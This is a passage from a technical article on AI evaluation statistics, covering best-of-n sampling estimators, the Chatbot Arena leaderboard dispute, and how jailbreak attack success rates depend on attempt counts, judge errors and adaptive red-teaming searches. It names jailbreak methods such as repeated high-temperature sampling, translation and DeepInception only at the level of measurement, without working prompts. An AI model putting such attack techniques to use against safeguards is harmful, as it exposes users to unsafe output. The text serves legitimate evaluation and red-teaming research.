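The weights require each output's probability under both policies, which companies that use a model through an API often can't obtain. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an estimator, BoN-DR, that doesn't need these probabilities when the new policy is best-of-n sampling from the old one. It uses the weight given earlier, n × F^(n−1), where F is the share of the old policy's answers that score lower than the one being weighted. An analyst can estimate F by drawing more answers to the same prompt and comparing scores.

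Raising the share of lower-scoring answers to the power n − 1 gives a weight that is too high on average, because the power magnifies overestimates of F more than underestimates. If 7 of 10 extra answers score below the logged one and n = 4, this weight is 4 × 0.7³ = 1.37. Schweisthal and colleagues instead count the groups of three extra answers in which the logged answer outscores all three. Ten answers form 120 groups of three, and the logged answer outscores every answer in 35 of them, so the weight is 4 × 35/120 = 1.17. This estimate is right on average for any pool of at least n − 1 extra answers.

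If the same answer can come up more than once, as often happens with short answers, the exact weight is (F^n − G^n) ÷ (F − G), where G is the share of answers that score strictly lower and F is the share that score lower or the same. The weight never exceeds n.

The analyst also uses this pool to compute the plug-in part. For every possible group of n answers, including the logged one, the analyst takes the predicted reward of the highest-scoring answer and averages the results. A counting formula gives the share of groups in which each answer scores highest, without listing the groups. The same pool works for every value of n under consideration. The extra answers need scores and predictions but no true rewards, so one reader's verdict per prompt is enough.

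The scorer that picks answers and the predictor that estimates their rewards can be different models, and neither has to be accurate. Schweisthal and colleagues prove that with enough logged data, the estimator's 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time even if the predictor is wrong. The proof assumes that the scorer and the predictor were built without the evaluation data.

### How the estimators performed

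In a synthetic test by Schweisthal and colleagues, a policy had 24 possible outputs. Sixteen were good, with average rewards of about 0.55 to 0.85, and made up 96% of its samples. The other eight had rewards of about 0.05 to 0.25, but the scorer overrated them by 0.65 and the predictor by 0.4. The team logged 4,096 outputs and repeated the test 300 times. In the table, coverage is how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true value.

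| n | Estimator | Bias | Interval width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Plug-in | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0% |
| 8 | Inverse probability weighting | 0.002 | 0.097 | 94.0% |
| 8 | Doubly robust | 0.001 | 0.052 | 94.7% |
| 256 | Plug-in | 0.369 | 0.004 | 0% |
| 256 | Inverse probability weighting | 0.002 | 0.377 | 88.7% |
| 256 | Doubly robust | 0.003 | 0.455 | 94.0% |

The scorer's error lifts two of the eight bad outputs above every good one. At n = 256, 92% of draws include at least one of these two, and it is selected. The predictor overrates those outputs by 0.4, so the plug-in estimate is too high by 0.92 × 0.4, or about 0.37. The estimate's intervals are narrow because they measure only the variation between prompts, not the predictor's error.

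The doubly robust interval is about a hundred times wider, but it can still show that best-of-256 sampling does harm. The true value at n = 256 is 0.29, so a typical interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.52, which is entirely below the 0.68 value of a single random output.

Schweisthal and colleagues also tested the estimators on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using three small language models to generate answers and two reward models to score them. They stored 512 answers to each problem and gave the estimators the correctness label for just one of them. With the weaker reward model, the score of the chosen answer rose steadily with n, while accuracy peaked and then fell. For one language model, Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy was highest at n = 1.

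The estimators did less well here at n = 256. The doubly robust intervals contained the true accuracy only 75% to 90% of the time, because the weights reduced 3,973 logged answers to an effective sample size of about 25. The inverse probability weighting intervals contained it 92% to 95% of the time but were 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide. The plug-in intervals never contained it, yet the plug-in estimate had the smallest typical error in all six combinations of language model and reward model, at 1 to 10 percentage points compared with 4 to 10 for the doubly robust estimate. A small bias can cause less error than a large variance, but more logged data would reduce only the variance.

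### Choosing n on the same data

A developer usually wants to compare many values of n and use the best one. Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for the winner's curse, because each is designed for a value of n fixed in advance.

Schweisthal and colleagues compared n = 1 with eight larger values from 2 to 256. If each of the eight lower confidence bounds had an independent 5% chance of being too high, there would be a 34% chance that at least one was. If any are too high, a developer who picks the most promising bound is likely to pick one of them.

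Simultaneous bounds are set far enough below the estimates that all eight hold together with 95% probability. An ordinary one-sided bound lies 1.645 standard errors below its estimate. Eight independent estimates would need a distance of about 2.49, but these estimates share the same data, so their errors are correlated and a smaller distance is enough. To find it, Schweisthal and colleagues multiply each prompt's deviation from the average by a random number, using the same number for every n, and record the largest resulting error, measured in standard errors. They repeat this 2,000 times and use the 95th percentile of the results as the distance.

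The fallback rule computes simultaneous lower bounds on the improvement of each n over n = 1 and picks the n with the highest bound. If no bound is above zero, it keeps n = 1. For example, the estimated gain might be 3 points at n = 4, with a standard error of 1, and 5 points at n = 64, with a standard error of 2.5. If each bound is 2.2 standard errors below its estimate, the bounds are 0.8 and −0.5. The rule picks n = 4, although n = 64 has the higher estimate.

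The table shows the average change in GSM8K accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a single random answer.

| Reward model and language model | Always n = 256 | Highest doubly robust estimate | Fallback rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, Qwen | −1.50 | −0.82 | −0.19 |
| Weaker, Llama | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Weaker, Gemma | +4.23 | +4.51 | +3.98 |
| Stronger, Qwen | +3.11 | +2.91 | +2.23 |
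| Stronger, Llama | +15.92 | +15.07 | +14.12 |
| Stronger, Gemma | +23.71 | +22.91 | +20.57 |

The fallback rule avoided most of the harm from the weaker reward model and gave up some of the gain from the stronger one. In the first row, picking the highest estimate reduced accuracy in 73% of repetitions, while the fallback rule did so in 14%. The rule's guarantee limits this rate to about 5%, but the guarantee holds only with enough data, and the doubly robust intervals were too narrow at large n. Adding n = 512 to the list raised the rate to 33%. With inverse probability weighting, the rule reduced accuracy in only 1% of repetitions, but it gained just 0.38 of the available 3.11 points when Qwen used the stronger reward model. A developer using the doubly robust version should therefore leave out values of n about which the logged data provide little information.

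### Sample splitting and the reusable holdout

A simpler approach is to choose n on one part of the data and estimate its value on another, so the errors in that estimate have no influence on which n is chosen. Schweisthal and colleagues split GSM8K this way, using 3,500 problems to fit the predictor, 3,973 to estimate values and choose n, and 1,319 to measure the accuracy of the choice.

Splitting the data in half multiplies the standard error by 1.41, so an ordinary bound of 1.645 standard errors widens to 2.33 full-data standard errors. Simultaneous bounds for eight candidates extend at most 2.49 standard errors and can also use all the data for the choice, so the two methods are about equally good. For 50 independent candidates, simultaneous bounds extend about 3.1 standard errors, while the bound from splitting stays at 2.33. Splitting doesn't correct a plug-in estimate whose predictor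 makes the same error on both halves, as the refugee simulation showed.

Both methods assume that the developer stops after one round. In practice, a developer sees a disappointing result on the held-out data, changes the model and tests it again. After enough rounds, the developer has used the held-out data to choose the model, so they no longer provide an independent check.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a remedy in *The reusable holdout* (2015). The developer works freely on a training set but can query the held-out set only through a program, which compares the two sets' averages. If the averages differ by less than a tolerance with random noise added, the program returns the training average, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. Otherwise, it returns the held-out average plus noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. If the training average is 84%, the developer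 would get 84% when the held-out average is 83%, but roughly 62% when it is 62%. Once the budget runs out, the developer needs new held-out data.

This method allows many rounds of testing, but the answers are noisier and the program can reveal overfitting only a limited number of times. It suits developers who keep designing new candidates in response to earlier results, provided that they can't see the held-out data directly. It would be unnecessary for testing eight values of n listed in advance.

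### The Chatbot Arena dispute

The best-documented argument about this kind of selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. Users enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points has a 64% chance of beating it in a vote. Developers can test unreleased models under anonymous labels. LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the site, published rules under which a developer received an unreleased model's result privately once the model had enough votes, and the model then left the site.

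For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected votes from the site and identified the private models. They found that Meta had tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4. Google had tested 10, and academic labs none. According to the paper's conference abstract, the developer with 27 variants published one, which took second place. They argued that publishing only the best result inflates scores. Several of them worked at Cohere, a competing developer with models on the leaderboard.

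In an experiment they also ran on the site, two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. In one version of a separate simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena estimated the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes and said it disappears as new users vote. It also argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and noted that the confidence intervals for the identical copies, roughly ±27 and ±20 points, overlap.

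### Better variants and lucky votes

A variant can win a private test because it is better or because it happened to get favorable votes. If Arena collects fresh votes after the release, only the advantage from being better remains.

The two sides' simulations measured different things. Singh and colleagues drew each variant's true score from a normal distribution and recorded the highest, so their 100 points come entirely from real differences between variants. The best of ten draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which implies that they assumed a standard deviation of about 65 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note in Arena's defense, objects that the result depends entirely on this assumed variance. Arena simulated identical models, so its 11 points are due to luck alone.

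A rough calculation supports Arena's figure. With 3,000 votes in evenly matched contests, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The table gives the expected inflation, in points, when a developer tests identical copies and publishes the highest score.

| Votes per copy | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 12 | 16 | 17 |
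| 3,000 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Arena's estimate of 11 points was for 3,000 votes, but it had been listing privately tested models after 2,000. An inflation of 16 points is far below 100, but it could still move a model several places, since two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 17 points apart with four other models between them.

Luck matters less if the variants really differ. If 27 variants have true scores with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each receives 2,000 votes, the winner's score averages 43 points above the typical variant's. Of those, 37 points are real and 6 are luck. So Singh and colleagues were right that private selection inflates scores, but their simulation can't show by how much, and most of a large gain would probably remain if the winner were scored again on new votes.

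The overlapping intervals are consistent with the point about identical copies. A gap of 17 points is about what chance would produce with so few votes. Picking the higher of the two scores favors upward chance errors, so publishing it would overstate the model by about 7 points on average.

Whether a real gain is legitimate depends on the quantity being estimated. Singh and colleagues describe a case in which a weaker family of models outranks a stronger one because its developer picked the best of many variants while the other developer submitted only one. The ranking would be wrong as a comparison of typical variants, but right for someone choosing between the two released models, as long as Arena's votes reflect that person's needs and the released models are the ones Arena tested.

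Llama 4 failed the second condition. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version Arena tested was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the public version separately.

The first condition is harder to check. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues distinguish overfitting to a fixed dataset from specializing in the kinds of tasks in a test. Reusable-holdout methods prevent overfitting to a fixed dataset. Fresh votes don't correct for specialization, because they come from the same kinds of users and prompts. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objected that a language model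 had judged the test built from its prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model's score from real voters would have risen.

### What Arena changed

Arena denied having an unstated policy that favored some developers, citing its 2024 rules. But it promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, which suggests the rules had not made this clear. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* from mid-2025 includes this permission, along with promises to list retired models publicly and to share all the votes behind the leaderboard.

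In September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began marking the score of a privately tested model as "preliminary" until the model had enough fresh votes after release. This directly addresses the inflation from luck, but Arena hasn't said in its published rules that it discards the earlier votes. If it combines them with an equal number of fresh ones, about half the inflation remains, and reducing it to a tenth takes nine fresh votes for every earlier one. Arena can drop old votes, as it did in July 2026 when it limited one model's scores on four leaderboards to votes from that month onward, without giving a reason.

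As of late October 2026, the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* also address the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a score listed at an early release on Arena must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit how many variants a developer could test at once, for example to three. Under the October 2026 rules, Arena still keeps private results private and sets no fixed limit. It also promises to share only portions of the data, whereas in 2025 it promised to share all the leaderboard votes. A reader who sees a preliminary score can't tell whether the developer tested two variants or 27, and so can't estimate how much of the score is luck.

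## What attack success rates from adaptive search measure

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the tester made, just as a leaderboard score is hard to interpret without knowing how many variants the developer tested. The rate is the share of goals achieved in at least one attempt, so a tester who makes 50 attempts at each of 100 goals and achieves 80 of them can report 80%, even if 4,920 of the 5,000 attempts failed.

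### Four choices behind one percentage

In the framework that Chouldechova and colleagues propose, four choices give an attack success rate a definite meaning. Three appeared in the earlier comparison of jailbreaks: the mix of harmful requests (the goal distribution), the success criterion, and the attacker's resources and information (the conditions). The fourth is the counting rule, which turns the results of individual attempts into a success or failure for each goal, and then into an overall rate.

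The table shows how much the counting rule matters if every attempt has an independent 30% chance of success.

| Counting rule | What the tester reports | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | Share of goals achieved on a single attempt | 30% |
| At least one of 10 | Share of goals achieved on any of ten attempts | 97% |
| All of 10 | Share of goals achieved on every one of ten attempts | under 0.001% |
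| Best of 10 templates | Highest rate that any one of ten prompt templates reaches over 100 goals | about 37% |

*The Great Pretender* (2026) explains that "at least one" suits an attacker who needs only one success, while a high rate under "all" shows that an attack works reliably. The 7 extra points for the best template come from the winner's curse and would disappear on new goals. Readers can't always tell which rule a paper used. Chouldechova and colleagues found the label "Top-1" used for both "at least one" and "best template".

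The choice of test requests can make a success rate as misleading as the way successes are counted. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on 160 requests meant to violate AI providers' usage policies, and highlighted a success rate above 80% for political requests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten political requests and concluded that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven arguably would, and answering two clearly would not. Several of the requests only asked whether the model could do something forbidden.

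### One attempt or many

If each attempt at a goal has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance per attempt | k = 10 | k = 50 | k = 100 | k = 392 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 32% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

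Real goals differ in difficulty, so a model's average attack success rate for one attempt doesn't determine its rate for many. Suppose the average is 20%. If every goal has a 20% chance, an attacker with 50 attempts at each achieves practically all of them. If a fifth of the goals always succeed and the rest never do, 50 attempts still achieve only 20%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the cases in between by drawing each goal's chance from a beta distribution. With parameters of 0.2 and 0.8, the average is still 20% and most goals are near 0% or 100%, and 50 attempts achieve 61% of the goals.

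### Comparing 392 attempts with one

Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their attack, Generation Exploitation, had a success rate of 0.89 against one of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, compared with 0.31 for an older attack called GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues noted that the two rates were measured differently. Generation Exploitation produced 392 responses to each request, eight at each of 49 sampling settings, and a scoring model picked one for the judge. GCG ran 500 optimization steps on each request but produced only one response at the end. With 392 responses, a 1% chance of success per response gives at least one success 98% of the time, so the two rates can't show which attack is better. A fairer comparison would count GCG as successful if any of 392 prompts from its 500 steps worked.

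Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether the sampling settings mattered by drawing 49 responses to each of 100 requests at every setting. The success rate for one attempt stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is), while the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose steadily with temperature. Raising the temperature made many requests less likely to succeed on a given attempt, but it gave others a small chance where they had almost none, and a small chance per attempt becomes a large chance of at least one success in 49.

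In a simpler experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues compared repetition with the jailbreaks that Chu and colleagues had tested. Chu and colleagues had allowed most jailbreaks about 50 attempts per request but the unmodified requests only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests unmodified to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In the original study, the strongest jailbreak had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the 5-point gap is weak evidence that the strongest jailbreak worked better than repetition.

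The 83% probably overstates real harm. Some of the 160 requests were not harmful, and outputs at such a high temperature can be incoherent, which makes the judge more likely to make mistakes. But the figure was mainly meant as a baseline, and for that it only needs to have the same flaws as the rates it is compared with. If a new jailbreak can't beat plain repetition under the same judge, the comparison gives no evidence that its prompts add anything.

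*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon et al., 2026) repeated the experiment at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, sending each of 50 unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 100 times. On a single attempt, none of the 50 succeeded under any of the paper's three judges. After 100 attempts, 50% had succeeded under the strictest judge, and an informal estimate from reading the responses by hand was 42%. The same success rate per response could produce both results. If each response had a 0.7% chance of success, 100 attempts per request would succeed on about half the requests, but one attempt per request would fail on all 50 about 70% of the time.

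### Giving attacks equal budgets

The same study shows that the ranking of attacks can depend on how many attempts each is allowed. Against Vicuna, another open model, an attack called rewriting had a 64% success rate with up to 25 responses per request, while one called DeepInception had a 32% success rate with only one. When both could use up to five responses, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. The change also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat the runs to see how much the rates vary by chance.

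*Fair ASR* (2026) argues that sharing datasets and judges is not enough for a fair comparison, and it compares attacks that make the same number of calls to the target model. These attacks can still differ in total computation, since some use other models heavily or do a lot of processing between calls.

A tester who logs every attempt can avoid choosing a single budget. If M logged attempts at a goal include c successes, the chance that N of them, picked at random, include at least one success is

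1 − C(M − c, N) ÷ C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two successes in 100 attempts, the same log gives 2% for one attempt, 19% for 10 and 75% for 50. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) warns that such a figure describes an attacker's chances only if the attempts really differ. A model that gives the same answer to the same prompt every time has made one attempt, however often the tester repeats it. The paper recommends reporting the number of distinct responses divided by the number of attempts, which was at least 0.97 in its main experiments.

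### How a judge's errors change the rate

So far the examples have mostly treated the judge as correct. For a single attempt per goal, the expected rate that a fallible judge reports is

measured rate = T × true rate + F × (1 − true rate),

where T is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and F is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how two equally safe systems can appear different. Attacks on both systems truly succeed half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. Those figures imply the following error rates.

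| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes recognized (T) | 76% | 90% |
| Failures mistaken for successes (F) | 16% | 30% |
| Measured rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

A tester who knows T and F for each system can calculate the true rate as (measured rate − F) ÷ (T − F), which is 0.5 for both systems. Knowing only that the judge is 80% accurate is not enough to calculate the true rate.

Judges treat systems differently in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study whose judges often misclassified one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error that was rare with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge put the attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%, so the two judges disagreed about which model the attack worked on more often.

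Attacks can also produce different errors. Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks with a keyword rule, a trained classifier, and a language model following written criteria. The keyword rule counts any response without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack. The table shows results for three of the attacks, each averaged over three target models.

| Attack | Keyword rule | Classifier | Language model |
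|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks under the keyword rule and the classifier, and last under the language model. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the translated responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The language model was clearly more accurate there, but it isn't an independent judge of every attack, because the same model wrote the persuasive prompts.

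### Searches that collect the judge's mistakes

More attempts per goal create more chances for a judge's false alarms as well as for real successes. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with 50 attempts per goal, the judge would report success on 39.5% of goals for a model that never does anything harmful. With 392 attempts, the figure is 98%.

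The next table compares that perfectly safe model with one that gives a harmful response 0.1% of the time. The judge recognizes 90% of the harmful responses.

| Attempts per goal | Safe model, measured | Unsafe model, measured | Unsafe model, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 42% | 4.9% |
| 392 | 98.1% | 98.6% | 32% |

An attacker with 392 attempts would actually achieve a third of the goals on one model and none on the other, but the measured success rates are almost identical. A judge that is right about 99% of individual responses is far too inaccurate for this search.

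The 98% is a worst case for a 1% error rate, because real errors tend to cluster on particular goals. If the judge flags 20% of the harmless responses to one goal in twenty, and none of the responses to the others, its average error rate is still 1%, but the measured rate can't exceed 5% however many attempts are made. How much a search inflates the measured rate therefore depends on how the errors are spread across goals, which can't be determined from the average error rate.

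*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports how people labeled 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. The responses came from four models under five kinds of attack. The labelers counted a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work, and they still found many false alarms. In one comparison, a best-of-N attack, which can make up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest measured success rate of the attacks shown, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

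The paper also tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and they did little better than chance. The sample contained only responses that one judge had already flagged as harmful, so it left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The judges' accuracy on all responses would be higher. But a search reports the responses that a judge flags, so accuracy on flagged responses matters more for an attack success rate.

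### Correcting the rate

Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful, and recall, or T, is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974 for a specialized safety classifier. Three chat models used as judges had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

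Both Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommend multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision. This removes false alarms but doesn't add back the successes the judge missed. If a judge with 0.90 precision and 0.30 recall reports a rate of 20% on single attempts, the correction gives 18%, but the true rate is 18% ÷ 0.30 = 60%.

Precision also changes with the true rate of harmful responses. A judge that recognizes 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones has a precision of 90% when half the responses are harmful, and 32% when 5% are. A tester who measures precision on a strong attack and applies it to a weak one will overstate the weak attack's success rate. The safest practice is to have people label a random sample of the responses that each search selected.

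*A Coin Flip for Safety* also suggests collecting several flagged responses per goal instead of stopping at the first. If each has an independent 30% chance of being truly harmful, the chance that at least one of five is harmful is 83%. The chance is lower if the judge tends to repeat the same mistake on a goal.

### Using one judge to select and another to score

Using one judge to select a response and a second to score it should help, because the second judge scores only one response per goal. For a perfectly safe model and 392 attempts per goal, a second judge with an independent 1% false positive rate would give an attack success rate of 1% instead of 98%.

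In the sampling experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, however, using a separate scorer lowered the success rate only modestly. Most of the successes may have been real. The scorer and the judge may also have made the same mistakes, which is plausible because Huang and colleagues had trained the two in the same way on different samples of the same kind of data. Distinguishing these explanations would require human labels, so the small drop is only weak evidence that the judge was accurate.

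Even judges from different developers can share errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, three of the judges were right on 51% to 59% of the balanced sample, but on only 17% to 30% of the responses that all the other judges got wrong. If their errors had been independent, the two ranges would have been about the same. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong, so a panel vote would not have helped.

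### A search that learns where to look

The attempts in the examples so far don't influence one another, but many automated red-teaming systems use the result of each test to choose the next. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from Microsoft Research. One language model, the Challenger, writes each test and can see the earlier results when it does. The target model responds, and a third model, the Judge, decides whether the response is a failure.

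The system first tests each of 12 risk categories once. For most later tests, it chooses a category by Thompson sampling. For each category with f failures in n tests, it draws a random number from a beta distribution with parameters f + 1 and n − f + 1, then picks the category with the highest number. A category with many failures tends to get a high number, but one with few tests can still get the highest.

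A single early failure can strongly affect which categories the system tests next. Suppose it has tested each of 12 categories once and found a failure in only one. It then has a 43% chance of picking that category for the next test and about a 5% chance of picking each of the others. Zhang and colleagues describe a 99-test run in which the initial scan of 12 tests found no failures and the 13th test found one. Of the 87 tests after the scan, 58 went to two categories.

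This is an efficient way to find failures, but it changes what the overall failure rate means. Suppose a model fails 60% of tests in two categories and 6% in the other ten. The overall rate would be 15% if the tests were spread evenly across categories, but 42% if two thirds of them were in the two weak categories. Reweighting the categories would correct only part of this, because the Challenger also adapts its tests within each category to whatever worked before. If the model happens to pass the first few tests in a weak category, that category may also get so few more that the weakness never shows.

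Zhang and colleagues measured how much the result depends on the search. They kept Kimi K2.6 as the target and used each of seven models as Challenger and as Judge, in all 49 pairings. The measured failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%. The choice of Challenger accounted for 73.9% of the variation, the choice of Judge for 5.6%, and the pairing for the remaining 20.5%. They ran each pairing only once, so some of that last share may be due to chance.

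More tests made the attack success rates steadier but did not make them agree. With GPT-5.5 as the Challenger, the average over the seven Judges moved by only 0.1 percentage points between 225 and 285 tests, but the individual rates settled between 27.7% and 77.0%. Each rate had converged on how often a particular search succeeded, so a developer who saw only one flat curve could easily mistake it for an accurate estimate of how often the model fails.

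The Judges seem to have differed more in where they steered the search than in how they scored the same response. Six models reviewed the verdicts from one run and agreed with 98.9% of them. But the review involved no people, and the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* often agreed on wrong answers.

Zhang and colleagues state that their rates describe what the search discovered, not how often failures occur in use. The results are still useful for deciding what to fix. Comparing two models under the same Challenger, Judge and budget also shows how much this search finds in each. Automated auditors that look for misconduct can adapt their searches in a similar way, so their results should also be read as what the search found.

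### Red teaming as an existence proof

Many red teamers would reply that they aren't trying to measure a rate. They want to show that a failure can happen and to discover problems that nobody had thought to test for. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red teaming can produce valuable examples without measuring anything, and they direct their criticism at people who compare success rates.

The reply is good when the conclusion is only that a failure is possible. If one prompt gets the company's model to reveal a customer's address, the company needs to fix the problem whether the tester found it on the first attempt or the ten-thousandth. The choice of goals doesn't matter either, and adaptive search helps because it finds the example sooner. A person can read the one response, which removes most of the concern about automated judges. The tester still has to show that the response is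 harmful and that a real attacker could obtain it. A failure that appears only at a temperature of 2.0 is weak evidence about a product whose users can't change the temperature.

Claims that one model is safer than another, that a new attack is stronger than an old one, or that a fix halved the risk all compare attack success rates, so the rates need matching goals, success criteria, conditions and counting rules. A rate that counts a success when at least one of 392 attempts works can be a good measure of what a persistent attacker can achieve with that many attempts, but it is a poor measure of how often an ordinary user will see harmful output.

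### When the search finds nothing

Although a successful attack proves that a vulnerability exists, failing to find one does not prove that there are none. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the absence of identified risks does not imply that the risks are low. Red teamers' findings depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have and how many rounds of attack they run.

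When Zhang and colleagues sent Kimi K2.6 a fixed set of stored prompts, two of the seven Judges found no failures. When GPT-5.5 wrote adaptive tests instead, the same two Judges reported failure rates of 67.7% and 73.7%. Even if many of those verdicts were wrong, the absence of failures on the stored prompts was weak evidence of safety.

A better search can still miss whole kinds of harm. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) argues that no human or automated attacker can find harms outside the set of goals the developers fixed in advance. Gaikwad gave non-English prompts to a current open-weight model and found harms that English benchmarks had missed.

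*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows that for common failures, finding none can be stronger evidence than reproducing a single failure. If a model failed 5% of the time, 100 independent tests would all pass only 0.6% of the time, so 100 passes make that failure rate very unlikely. If it failed once in a million times, all 100 tests would nearly always pass, and testers would need indirect ways to estimate the probability of such rare outputs.

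The same reasoning applies to an adaptive search if we replace the failure rate with the search's chance of detecting a weakness. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that its model has a serious weakness. If the red team would find such a weakness 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance that one exists to about 5%. If the team would find it only 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance only to about 41%.

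## Estimating failure rates in use from failures found by search

A developer who learns that a model can fail usually wants to know how often it will fail for users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes two ways that searching for failures can give a misleading answer. The search can overstate the risk by finding a failure so rare that no user would ever encounter it. It can also miss failures, and so understate the risk, because it explores the wrong kind of input or stops before reaching the worst cases.

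Even tiny failure rates matter when a model has many users. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, 2026). At that volume, a failure with a one-in-a-million probability per message would occur more than 2,500 times a day. Dorman and Gillman point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) that events developers never see in testing are likely to become prominent in use.

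### What turns found failures into a rate

A tester can use importance weights to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use from the results of a search, just as they can be used to evaluate a new policy on old test data. To compute the weights, the tester needs to know how likely the search was to produce each test input and how often users send that input. The search must also have a reasonable chance of producing every kind of input on which the model fails in ordinary use.

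Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that any red-teaming method can be used to estimate a failure rate if the tester can compute these weights, even if the search adapts as it runs. One of their methods changes its sampling distribution after every batch of tests, but its estimates can still be right on average because the tester knows which distribution each batch was drawn from.

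Logs from human red teams usually give no basis for weighting the prompts that worked, because nobody can calculate the probability that a particular person would write a particular prompt after a series of failed attempts. Team members also borrow each other's successful ideas and may not record the attempts that failed.

A company can sometimes estimate part of the overall failure rate by grouping the prompts. In the earlier example, the company's model invented a fact in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary summaries, but in 1 of 5 when the post contained contradictory dates. If 1 of every 1,000 posts in the company's traffic has contradictory dates, the 20% failure rate on those posts adds only 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate. This calculation assumes that the tester's posts resemble the real posts with contradictory dates. It also leaves out the ordinary posts, which account for about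 five times as many invented facts.

### Rates over outputs and rates over queries

Whether a user sees a failure depends on which query the user sends and which output the model happens to write. If r(x) is the probability that the model fails on query x, then

failure rate in use = average of r(x) over the queries that users send.

Suppose one model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on every query, and another always fails on 1 query in 10,000 and never on the rest. Both have a failure rate of 0.01% in use. A tester who picks one query and sends it 100,000 times will see about ten failures from the first model and almost certainly none from the second. Sending 100,000 different queries once each would produce about ten failures from either model, so it wouldn't distinguish them.

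Methods for rare failures therefore estimate different quantities. Some estimate r(x) for one query, some estimate the share of queries that cause a failure, and some use r(x) for a sample of queries to forecast the risk across many more queries.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

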